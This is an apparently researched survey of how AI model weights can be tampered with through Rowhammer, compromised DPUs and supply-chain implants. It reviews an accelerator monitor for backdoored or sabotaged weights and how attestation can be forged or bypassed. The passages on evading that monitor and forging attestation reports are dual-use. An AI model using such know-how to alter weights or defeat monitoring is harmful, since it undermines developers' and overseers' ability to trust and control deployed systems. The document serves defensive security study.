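Rowhammer gives an attacker little choice about which bits to change. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, their positions differ from one device to the next, and unwanted flips nearby can spoil a backdoor. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes how an attacker can work around these limits by first mapping a machine's vulnerable cells and then designing a backdoor that uses only the flips those cells allow.

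If a network card or DPU with malicious firmware could write to the memory that holds the weights, it would face none of these limits and could change any weight to any value. Error correction would not catch the change, because the hardware calculates new check bits for every normal write and so treats the altered weight as correct. The change also would not cause a rise in corrected errors, which can alert administrators to Rowhammer.

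Fourteen bit flips affect at most 14 weights, or 28 bytes in a 16-bit format, while a model with eight billion weights occupies about 16 gigabytes. An implant that could write whole values, like the compromised DPU in the Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration, might need fewer changes.

Choosing which weights to change is the harder part. In all the attacks on weights that aim for a particular behaviour, the attacker first searches a copy of the model for useful bits. Guo and colleagues estimate that a simple search of Qwen3-8B could take months, and used a faster method that skips unpromising weights. Anyone can download an open model and search it at leisure. If the model is secret, an attacker would probably have to steal the weights first or run the search on the compromised machine, and both would be easier to notice than changing 28 bytes.

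An attacker may be able to use a related open model to find which bits to flip. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that bit flips that damaged a language model also damaged models for images and text that developers had built on it. Flipping the same positions, with no new search, cut accuracy by at least half in the cases tested. This result concerns sabotage, and a precise backdoor may not transfer as well.

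### Faulty chips as an innocent explanation

Chips sometimes give wrong results without any tampering. When the hardware raises no error signal, this is called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large training runs to hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use. Error-correcting memory protects stored data, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) points out that faults in unprotected circuits can still corrupt results.

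Such faults are routine in large training runs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives Meta's total as 419 unexpected interruptions, so silent corruption caused about 1 in 70.

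The same paper cites an estimate that silent corruption affects about 1 in 1,000 of Meta's machines. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, with eight in each server, would contain about two faulty servers. All of these figures leave out corruption that nobody noticed, so the true rates are probably higher.

*TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some of these errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave persistent damage. The size of the initial error is a poor predictor of which will happen.

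Tampering can be mistaken for a hardware fault. An engineer who sees one server give a strange answer that another server does not give will reasonably suspect a bad chip. The engineer would naturally take the server out of service, restart it and replace parts. That would fix a real fault, but if the weights had been altered, it would erase them from memory before anyone had compared them with the originals.

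A few signs could help distinguish tampering from an accidental hardware fault. A defective arithmetic circuit gives wrong results but normally leaves the stored weights unchanged. If the weights on a server that only answers questions no longer match their reference hash, tampering or a memory fault is more likely. Errors that all concern one country or one customer would also be suspicious, because hardware defects wouldn't be expected to affect only one subject. These signs are weaker during training, because the weights change constantly and wrong calculations soon affect them.

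### A monitor inside the accelerator

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a small monitor to the accelerator. It records statistics on each layer's outputs, such as how many are close to zero and how widely they are spread. A small classifier compares these with a profile of the clean model and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The monitor then identifies the layers that have shifted most and sets any extreme weights in them to the layer's average.

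In tests, the classifier's detection accuracy was up to 98% for image models and 74% to 95% for language models. Repairs brought image models close to their original accuracy but only partly restored language models. The researchers estimate that the monitor would add less than 4% to the accelerator's area and less than 3% to its energy use, and would slow answers by about 10%, or 6% in a lighter setting.

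Nobody has yet measured this accuracy and this overhead on the same device. The accuracy figures come from a software simulation on a GPU that uses three classifiers together, while the overhead figures are for a circuit design with a single, much smaller classifier.

The monitor also seems better at detecting sabotage than at detecting a careful backdoor, which gives it little to detect until the trigger appears. The repair works best on extreme values, so it could miss some of the flips made by Guo and colleagues, who allowed only those that kept each weight within its layer's existing range.

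Rowhammer should not be able to disable the monitor, because the monitor keeps its few kilobytes of data in a type of on-chip memory that Rowhammer does not affect. However, the accelerator's trusted firmware sets up the monitor, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controlled that firmware could access the monitor's settings. The monitor would then offer no more protection than the platform beneath it. They rely on startup checks to protect the firmware, and also acknowledge that a hardware Trojan could bypass any monitor on the same chip.

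## What remote attestation proves and where it fails

A compromised machine can falsify any check it runs on itself, so remote attestation leaves the decision to another computer, called the verifier. The machine records hashes of the firmware and software it loads, a protected chip signs the record, and the verifier compares it with values it already trusts. A developer might require attestation from a rented server before sending it a secret model.

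### How a machine reports what it has loaded

The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the machine must include it in the signed reply. Without the nonce, an attacker could save a reply from before the tampering and use it to answer later requests.

The machine starts collecting measurements as soon as it powers on. On many servers, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) keeps a running value that software can add to but not overwrite. Each boot stage hashes the next one before starting it, and the TPM combines this measurement with the value it already holds:

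new value = H(old value ‖ measurement),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. The running value returns to zero only when the server restarts.

As a simplified example, suppose H multiplied the old value by 7, added the measurement and kept the last three digits.

| Stage | Approved measurement | Running value | Measurement on an altered server | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
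| Start | | 000 | | 000 |
| UEFI | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 275 | 159 | 618 | 502 |
| Kernel | 803 | 916 | 803 | 317 |

Both servers have the same kernel, but the altered boot loader changes the final value from 916 to 317. In this toy version, the malicious loader could hide the change by recording 402 as the kernel's measurement, which would bring the final value back to 916. With a real 256-bit hash, finding such a number would take about 2^256 guesses.

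A malicious loader can't remove its own measurement, because the UEFI firmware recorded it before the loader ran. But the loader can record false measurements for everything that loads later, so after one bad measurement, all the later ones are unreliable. The root of trust runs first, so nothing measures it.

The TPM signs the running value and the nonce with a private key that never leaves the chip. To check that the key belongs to a genuine chip, the verifier follows a chain of certificates, each signed by the next, up to a root certificate from the manufacturer. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the known hashes of approved firmware and software.

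A successful check often triggers the release of a secret, such as a decryption key. In the design NVIDIA recommends for confidential AI, the developer's model stays encrypted until a key server verifies the reports from both the processor and the GPU. The server then sends the decryption key into protected memory.

### Confidential computing on processors

Confidential computing applies attestation to a single virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both treat the server's UEFI, hypervisor and administrators as possible attackers. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key it creates for that virtual machine alone, and network cards and other devices can't access this memory directly.

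The processor also records a launch measurement, a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. When the virtual machine requests a report, the processor signs the launch measurement together with the version of its security firmware. The virtual machine can add 64 bytes of its own data to the report, usually to hold the nonce.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. The GPU needs a processor that supports TDX or SEV-SNP, because its driver runs inside the protected virtual machine. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and the Ohio State University pieced together how the GPU and processor establish trust.

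The GPU contains several small control processors, which start in sequence after their firmware passes signature checks. One of them then agrees on a shared secret with the driver, and the two derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU also turns on a firewall against the host. When Gu and colleagues read the H100's control registers from the host with the firewall on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero.

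The driver's side then requests an attestation report from the GPU. A chain of five certificates links the key that signs the report to NVIDIA's root certificate, and the verifier uses its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads signed lists of approved hashes from NVIDIA, and the check fails if any hash doesn't match.

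Data then travels between the virtual machine and the GPU through a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The sender encrypts or signs the data before placing it there, and the receiver checks it on arrival. The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA relies on the firewall alone to protect this memory, because opening the GPU's package to probe it would be highly impractical.

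This arrangement should stop the attack that Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated. A compromised data processing unit (DPU) could still write to the staging buffer, but not to the virtual machine's private memory or the protected part of the GPU's memory.

### What outsiders cannot check in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues had to infer much of this from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages because NVIDIA has published little about the GPU's control processors. NVIDIA engineers said in a conference talk that one processor produces the attestation report, but the company's patents name a different one. Both are inside the trusted part of the GPU, so the difference probably doesn't matter for security, but it shows how little an outsider can confirm. The researchers also found 1,042 register fields that still returned non-zero values to the host, and NVIDIA has not explained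 what most of them do.

Researchers identified six paths for data between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path that carries the driver's commands, the commands are encrypted but the pointers that track the queue are not. An attacker on the host could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or skip commands. On two other paths, the attacker could tamper with the signals that report when tasks have finished, including the task of erasing GPU memory before reuse. They also found that the time a transfer takes may reveal its size.

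None of these findings is a working attack on a model. The GPU still checks signatures on many commands, which may stop an attacker from running altered ones. The bigger gap is in the path that carries the weights, which is used by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on the GPU. CUDA is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could only infer that it encrypts the weights, and they marked its security as unknown. They tested a single H100 because their system did not support confidential computing across several GPUs. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

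### When the approved firmware is bad

Reference values come from the firmware vendor. If an intruder alters the code before the vendor builds and signs it, the vendor will publish the hash of the altered version as the approved one. Machines running the altered version will then pass attestation, and a machine running the clean version would fail. A compiler that inserts a backdoor, like the one Ken Thompson described, would have the same effect with nothing suspicious in the source code.

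Unintentional flaws are a more common problem. Attestation lets a verifier reject firmware with known flaws even if its signature is valid, but it can't help with flaws that nobody has found. The EDK II flaw was in the code for 18 years, and all that time a server with the flawed UEFI could have matched its reference values. An attack through that flaw changes the UEFI only in memory, after the server has measured it. The attacker's code could then load a malicious operating system and record the measurement of an approved one instead.

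### When the root of trust is altered

A hardware Trojan in the root of trust could defeat attestation completely by signing the approved hashes no matter what the machine had loaded. Nobody has publicly documented such a Trojan, but researchers have changed a root of trust after manufacture. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked the secure processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan chips, which starts before the main cores and signs the attestation reports. Milan chips were the first to support SEV-SNP.

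They first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the secure processor. They found that this code could write to the chip's fuses, which permanently store its most important secrets and settings. They wrote the hash of their own public key there, which made the chip accept firmware they had signed.

The attacker must control the server's software and the flash chip that stores its firmware, but doesn't have to open the case. A distributor or an earlier tenant with that control could carry out the attack before the customer receives the machine. Shen and Qin also warn that the 2021 flaw by itself lets someone in the supply chain plant code that survives Platform Secure Boot, AMD's check on the UEFI. The flaw is in the chip's permanent start-up code, so AMD can't remove it from chips it has sold. AMD advises protecting the flash chip, which an owner can do by rewriting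 it with an official image.

Open designs make some of these problems easier to find. After AMD published part of its secure processor's firmware in 2023, the researcher Tom Dohrmann found several flaws in it. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022, has a public circuit design as well as public firmware. Chip makers build it into larger chips, where it measures the firmware and signs the results.

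Caliptra derives its signing keys partly from measurements of the firmware, so altered firmware gets a different key and its signatures won't match the expected certificate. NVIDIA's GPUs do something similar. Publishing a design lets outsiders look for flaws and build the firmware themselves, but it doesn't prove that a factory made the published circuit.

### When someone extracts the signing key

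An attacker who has the signing key doesn't need to compromise the measurements, because they can sign any report they write. They could also use a forged report to obtain the decryption key for a secret model, which would give them the copy of the weights they need to plan a precise change.

AMD designed SEV-SNP to limit the damage from flaws in old firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, and the key that signs its reports depends on the firmware version. In simplified form, if the highest possible version is 255, then

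seed for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the root seed.

Hashing the seed for version 10 gives the seed for version 9, but nobody can run the hash backwards to get the seed for version 11. An attacker who breaks into version 10 therefore can't sign as a newer version. The scheme depends on the root seed, which is also the seed for version 255.

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan chips in two ways. In the first, they ran firmware signed with their own key and labelled as version 255. In the second, they recovered the seed bit by bit, which was possible because the chip blocked reading the fuses but not writing to them. With the root seed, they could forge a report for any firmware version, so even a verifier who required the latest version would accept the forged report.

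AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on the flaw disclosed in 2021. That isn't very reassuring, since someone who controls the server can reinstall the vulnerable firmware. However, the published attack applies only to Milan, and AMD has released several newer generations.

In 2025, two teams with overlapping members extracted Intel keys by recording memory traffic. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap targeted SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of virtual machines. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took less than 45 minutes.

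WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on the newer DDR5 that also costs less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

Both attacks work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. When an Intel processor signs a report, it picks a secret random number for that signature, which determines the entries it looks up in a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry, watched which entries the processor fetched, and worked out the number. They could then calculate the private key from the number and the signature. They did this on fully updated machines. SGX and TDX rely on the same Intel component to certify their signing keys, so the stolen key let the researchers forge reports for both.

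A stolen key identifies only one chip, so revoking that chip's certificate would stop the forgeries if anyone knew about the theft. A verifier can also accept reports only from a list of chips in trusted buildings. But many verifiers accept reports from any genuine chip, so an attacker can buy a server, take as long as needed to extract its key, and use the key anywhere.

### When nobody measures a component

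An attestation report covers only selected components. SEV-SNP does not need to measure the server's UEFI or BMC, because its design assumes that both may be malicious. This is safe only if the excluded parts can't affect the protected ones. Shen and Qin cite the BadAML attack, which used ACPI tables. These tables describe the hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs. The launch measurement did not include the tables, so a malicious host could use them to run its own code in the virtual machine's kernel.

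Attestation does not measure memory modules either. Each module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor. The 2024 BadRAM attack made a module report twice its real size, so two addresses led to the same physical memory, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker could use the second address to change or replay encrypted data protected at the first. Tom's Hardware's *BadRAM attack breaches AMD secure VMs using a Raspberry Pi Pico* states that the researchers used this to fake SEV-SNP attestation reports with $10 of hardware.

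BadRAM requires brief physical access to the memory module, or no physical access if the manufacturer left that chip unlocked. Eclypsium says a compromised BIOS could also enable the attack, which would let a firmware implant carry it out. AMD issued updates that check for duplicate addresses at start-up.

The next year, Battering RAM got around those checks with an interposer on DDR4 memory. The interposer behaved normally at start-up and created the duplicate addresses later. KU Leuven, the team's Belgian university, put the cost at less than 50 euros.

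DDR5 blocks this trick, but De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, found another. Their interposer, built from $159 of parts, makes the memory module discard selected writes without alerting the processor, which then reads the old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, they used it to replace the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. The processor then signed the false measurement with its genuine key, so the backdoored machine passed attestation.

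Similar attacks are possible without touching the hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one on SEV-SNP that reroutes the secure processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but the memory protections are never set up, so a malicious hypervisor can change a virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

### When the report comes from another machine

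A nonce shows that a report is recent, but it doesn't show which machine produced it. An attacker can forward the nonce to a clean server, collect its genuine reply and present it as their own.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a problem in the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. The client verifies a legitimate server but sends its data to a malicious one. A study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affects real products, including the system Meta uses to run AI on WhatsApp messages privately.

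GPU reports can be misused in the same way. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own, and ran an unprotected chatbot interface that still passed NVIDIA's attestation. This worked because they had already forged the processor's report. Normally, software in the protected virtual machine checks the GPU directly, and the processor's report shows that this software is genuine. Forging the processor's report removes that assurance, so the GPU report is then little evidence of which GPU is doing the work.

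### How the chip makers responded

The four best-known physical attacks from 2024 and 2025 differ in what they need and in whether the makers have fixed them.

| Attack | Cost | Access | What the attacker gains | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | $10 | Memory module, briefly | Forged SEV-SNP reports | AMD updated its firmware |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Interposer on DDR4 | Access to protected memory, including SGX attestation keys | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |
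| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Interposer on DDR4 | SGX attestation key | Out of scope for Intel |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Interposer on DDR5 | Intel attestation key, forged SGX and TDX reports | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |

Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption was never meant to protect integrity against someone with physical access, so it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It took the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD planned no fixes either, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and, for TEE.fail, its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

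Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on its newer server chips, which gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode also blocks part of DDRop, including its access to other customers' virtual machines, but not the forged launch measurement.

A full solution would require new processors. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can change the encryption in existing chips. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and could detect old data, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Server designs dropped both features to protect up to a terabyte.

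The makers' position is reasonable if the operator is honest and guards its buildings well. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that servers in a large cloud provider's data centre are harder to attack this way. But a supply-chain attacker handles the server before it reaches the data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways to carry out their attack, including interposers planted in transit, corrupt technicians and government orders. DDRop also requires control of the host's software, so someone who planted an interposer would still need a way into the server afterwards, such as a firmware implant.

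Physical attacks also matter more when the verifier distrusts the operator. For example, a regulator checking which model a developer was running would rely on a machine in the developer's building.

### What a valid report establishes

If none of these failures has occurred, a valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded firmware and software with approved hashes when it last started. Attestation would therefore expose many real implants, including LoJax, MoonBounce and CosmicStrand, which altered the UEFI firmware in the flash chip and so would have changed its measurement. This works only if the first measurement comes from the processor's silicon, because code in the rewritten flash chip could record a false one.

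The attestation report does not normally cover the model's weights. A developer can change this by building the virtual machine with a program that hashes the weights as it loads them. The launch measurement then covers that program, which can put the hash in the 64 bytes that the virtual machine adds to its report.

The launch measurement describes only what was loaded, at the moment of loading. A verifier can send a new nonce every minute, and the machine will sign the same measurement each time, even if an attacker has since used a flaw in the approved software to change the weights in memory.

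## States that attack private companies

Many of the attacks described so far need something ordinary criminals rarely have, such as a vendor's signing key, a server that hasn't yet reached its buyer, or influence over a chip's design years before anyone uses it. Governments are better placed to get them, and usually have to get them from private companies.

### Why companies are the targets

Companies own most of the technology that governments want to steal. They also run the phone systems, power grids and data centres that an intelligence service may want to monitor or disrupt. A state that compromises a supplier can use it to reach all the organisations it supplies, including some that would be much harder to attack directly.

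Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows how a supplier can be useful to an attacker whose target is someone else. Its drivers carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows accepted them. Neither company was involved in Iran's nuclear programme. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it.

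Banerjee cites Stuxnet as one of the few public examples of a state sabotaging another's technology. Stuxnet changed how centrifuges ran while showing their operators normal readings. A server that used altered weights while reporting the approved hash would mislead its operator in much the same way. Banerjee's only other example is Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. He suspects more cases exist, because victims don't like to publicise such attacks and attackers have no reason to.

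A government may also be able to order companies in its territory to cooperate. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, warns that AI developers will find it much harder to protect their models' weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

### The Aurora intrusions

In January 2010 Google announced that it had discovered a sophisticated intrusion the month before. It said the attack came from China and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers also targeted at least 20 other large companies, and Adobe confirmed an attack the same day Google made its announcement. The security firm McAfee, which named the campaign Operation Aurora, found that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in Internet Explorer to take control of a computer when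 an employee opened a malicious web page.

Google did not directly accuse the Chinese government, and Chinese officials called claims of government involvement groundless. WikiLeaks later published a US diplomatic cable in which a Chinese contact said that senior leaders had directed the operation. This is only one person's account, but it is consistent with the choice of targets.

Operation Aurora, usually remembered as theft, also threatened the integrity of companies' source code. McAfee found that the attackers had sought out the systems where companies store that code. Wired reported in March 2010 that they could have altered the code as well as copied it, though nobody has shown that they did.

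### Network equipment intercepted in transit

The best-documented case of a state tampering with hardware during delivery involves the US National Security Agency (NSA). In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from 2010, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. It describes how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to foreign targets. Staff took the shipments to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. In one case, the implant first contacted the agency several months later.

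A photograph published with the newsletter shows staff opening a box with a Cisco logo. Cisco said it did not help any government weaken its products, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. The US government has not publicly disputed that the newsletter is genuine. The operation relied on customers trusting a sealed box from a known manufacturer, although the manufacturers themselves were not the targets.

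In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had broken into the headquarters network of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. One aim was to learn how to exploit the equipment Huawei sold to other countries.

In December 2013, Der Spiegel published part of an NSA catalogue of implants. One implant targeted the start-up firmware of Dell PowerEdge servers and used System Management Mode to run while the operating system loaded. The catalogue dates from around 2008, so at least one state had firmware implants for ordinary data-centre servers about ten years before ESET found LoJax.

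### Poisoned updates from ASUS

In March 2019 the Russian security firm Kaspersky reported an attack it called ShadowHammer. The attackers had tampered with the program that the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS uses to update its customers' machines, including their UEFI firmware. Between June and November 2018, ASUS's own servers distributed a malicious version with a valid ASUS signature. About 57,000 Kaspersky users installed it, and the firm estimated that the total could be more than a million.

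The attackers targeted only a few of these computers. The malicious code compared each machine's MAC address, which identifies its network adapter, with a built-in list of about 600, and downloaded more malware only if it found a match. If a million computers received the update, about 1 in 1,700 was a target. Someone who tested the update on an untargeted computer would have seen nothing wrong, just as a tester can miss a model's backdoor by never using the trigger.

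ASUS said the attack had affected only a small number of devices, and released a clean version. Attribution is weaker here than in the other cases. Kaspersky found links to a group that Microsoft calls Barium and that other researchers connect to China, but these links don't establish that the Chinese government ordered the attack.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft and several governments disclosed that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, had broken into communications, energy, transport and other infrastructure organisations in the United States, including on Guam. The group got in through internet-facing devices such as firewalls. It then used stolen passwords and tools built into Windows, which left little malware to find. It hid its traffic by sending it through hacked routers in homes and small offices.

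In February 2024, US agencies said that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. Because many of the targets had little value for espionage, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. China denies this, and its national computer virus centre has accused the United States of inventing the group. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made somewhat ambiguous remarks at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, which the American officials present interpreted as an indirect acknowledgement of the attacks.

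Salt Typhoon attacked phone and internet companies. By the end of 2024, US officials had counted nine American victims. The intruders obtained large numbers of call records and reached systems that some companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. They relied mainly on known flaws in routers, then changed the routers' settings to keep their access. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* notes that US officials considered the breach so serious that they advised the public to use encrypted messaging. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries linked the campaign to three Chinese technology companies, which they said supplied China's military and intelligence services. China rejected the accusation.

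In both campaigns the attackers broke into devices already in service, so neither was strictly a supply-chain compromise. But routers and firewalls, like BMCs, run their own firmware and rarely run security software. The campaigns suggest that Chinese groups have a lot of practice with this kind of equipment.

### The breach of F5

F5 is an American company whose products direct and filter network traffic for large organisations. In October 2025 it disclosed a breach, discovered in August, in which a state-backed group had long-term access to its systems. The group had copied some of the source code for BIG-IP, F5's main product line, and details of flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. CISA ordered US federal agencies to update their F5 products because the stolen material could help attackers break into those products.

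F5 did not name the state that attacked it. Bloomberg reported that investigators suspected China, and F5 gave customers a guide to finding BRICKSTORM, malware that Google associates with a Chinese group. China denied involvement.

F5 said it found no evidence that the intruders had altered its source code or its process for building and releasing software, and two outside security firms that reviewed both agreed. This finding matters most for integrity because an altered release would have reached F5's customers with a valid signature.

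F5 also sells a version of BIG-IP that runs on NVIDIA's data processing units (DPUs) in AI data centres. A compromised DPU was one of the starting points for the attack that Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated. Nobody has reported that the stolen code was used to attack AI servers, but an attacker who could alter F5's releases might be able to get malicious code onto these DPUs.

### Whether state attacks are increasing

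The evidence for a rise in state attacks comes largely from companies that sell protection against them. HP's *New study highlights 100% rise in nation state cyberattacks* (2021) summarises HP-sponsored research by Mike McGuire, a criminologist at the University of Surrey. McGuire analysed more than 200 incidents associated with states since 2009 and found that the number of "significant" ones had doubled between 2017 and 2020, which is growth of about 26% a year.

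Businesses were the most common target, at 35% of incidents, followed by cyberdefence organisations (25%), media and communications (14%), government bodies (12%) and critical infrastructure (10%). McGuire also counted more than 27 supply-chain attacks associated with states between 2017 and 2020, a period that includes the SolarWinds breach. Half of all the incidents involved cheap tools that anyone could buy online. Only a fifth involved sophisticated, custom-made tools, a category that would include a firmware implant for a particular server.

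The study covers only known attacks, and the number of these depends on how many attacks are made public. If states carry out N operations in a year, and outsiders discover a fraction p of them and identify a state as responsible, then

recorded attacks = N × p.

If p rises from 10% to 20%, the record will show a 100% increase even though N has stayed the same.

There are good reasons to think p has risen. More companies now search for intrusions and publish what they find. Governments have also become more willing to name the attackers. The United States first charged foreign military hackers in May 2014, when it accused five Chinese officers of breaking into American companies. Since December 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to report serious incidents publicly, usually within four business days of judging them serious. F5, which might have said nothing ten years earlier,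 reported its breach under this rule after the Justice Department allowed a delay.

Outsiders may still see only a small fraction of state attacks. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, about as many as McGuire found for all countries in 12 years. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A small change in the share that becomes public could therefore have a large effect on the trend.

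In a widely reported online poll commissioned by HP (2024), 19% of 803 people responsible for IT and security in six countries said that state attackers targeting the physical supply chains of PCs, laptops or printers had affected their organisation. The figure for the United States was 29%.

Those respondents probably interpreted "affected" loosely, which could include a delayed delivery, a warning from a supplier or the cost of extra checks. If their organisations had all received tampered devices, the survey would have found about 150 victims of a kind of attack with very few confirmed cases. In the same survey, 51% worried that they could not verify whether a device's hardware or firmware had been tampered with in transit, so many may not have known whether it had happened to them. HP used the results to recommend its own products for detecting tampering. The survey is better evidence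 of what buyers fear than of what has happened to them, and it did not cover servers or AI chips.

Later figures from other companies should also be read with caution. The Cipher Brief reports that CrowdStrike, a security software company, saw China-linked activity grow by 150% in 2024, with some industries facing three times as many attacks as the year before. A security company mainly sees its own customers' networks, so its count can rise because it has more customers or better sensors.

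By contrast, Google's count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available, did not rise steadily. It was 63 in 2022, 98 in 2023 and 75 in 2024. The share in products made for businesses grew from 37% in 2023 to 44% in 2024, and most of these zero-days were in security and network products like those attacked in the Typhoon campaigns. However, Google sells security services, and its count includes zero-days used by criminals and spyware companies as well as states.

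The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, keeps a public list of state-sponsored operations and sells no security products. But it relies on the same published reports, so its count also rises when more attacks become public.

Some of the increase is probably real, since companies' networks now hold more of what governments want, and more governments can now steal it. None of these figures can separate that growth from the effects of better detection and more open attribution. The shift towards network equipment is somewhat better supported than the overall rise, because technical evidence can establish which product an attacker used even when the attacker is unknown.

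### Grading attackers by capability

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The figures for each category are rough upper limits. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories, each of which has a matching security level.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
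|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable person, for weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
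| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

OC3 includes insiders because they already have access, although they have much less money and often less skill than a criminal group. Attackers in the top two categories, OC4 and OC5, can also draw on state resources, such as legal protection for their staff and the ability to intercept communications. The leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5.

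The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through the software supply chain as highly feasible at every level. They thought compromising the hardware supply chain would be much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence, which most amateurs lack. Both RAND reports are about theft, so they may underestimate the difficulty of tampering, which also requires working out which weights to change.

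The price of equipment is a poor guide to an attack's category. The devices used to extract Intel's attestation keys cost less than $1,000, which is within an OC1 budget, but getting one into a particular company's servers would cost far more. A state may have already paid much of that cost. RAND points out that states build tools and infrastructure they can reuse, so one more operation costs them far less than the first. An implant for a widely used BMC would be a good example of a reusable tool.

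### Attacks on chip makers and AI developers

State-linked groups have been attacking chip companies for years, mainly to steal their designs. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that a group called Chimera, which researchers link to China, had access to the network of the chip maker NXP from late 2017 until early 2020. The group stole chip designs, although NXP said the breach caused no material damage. In July 2025 the security firm Proofpoint reported that three groups aligned with the Chinese state had sent malicious emails to Taiwanese chip companies that spring.

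Such thefts could help with later tampering, because an attacker has to understand a design before adding a hardware Trojan to it. But stolen designs also have commercial value, and there is no public evidence that these groups wanted them for anything else.

AI developers have been targets too. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a suspected Chinese group had emailed malware to its employees, and that its defences had blocked the messages.

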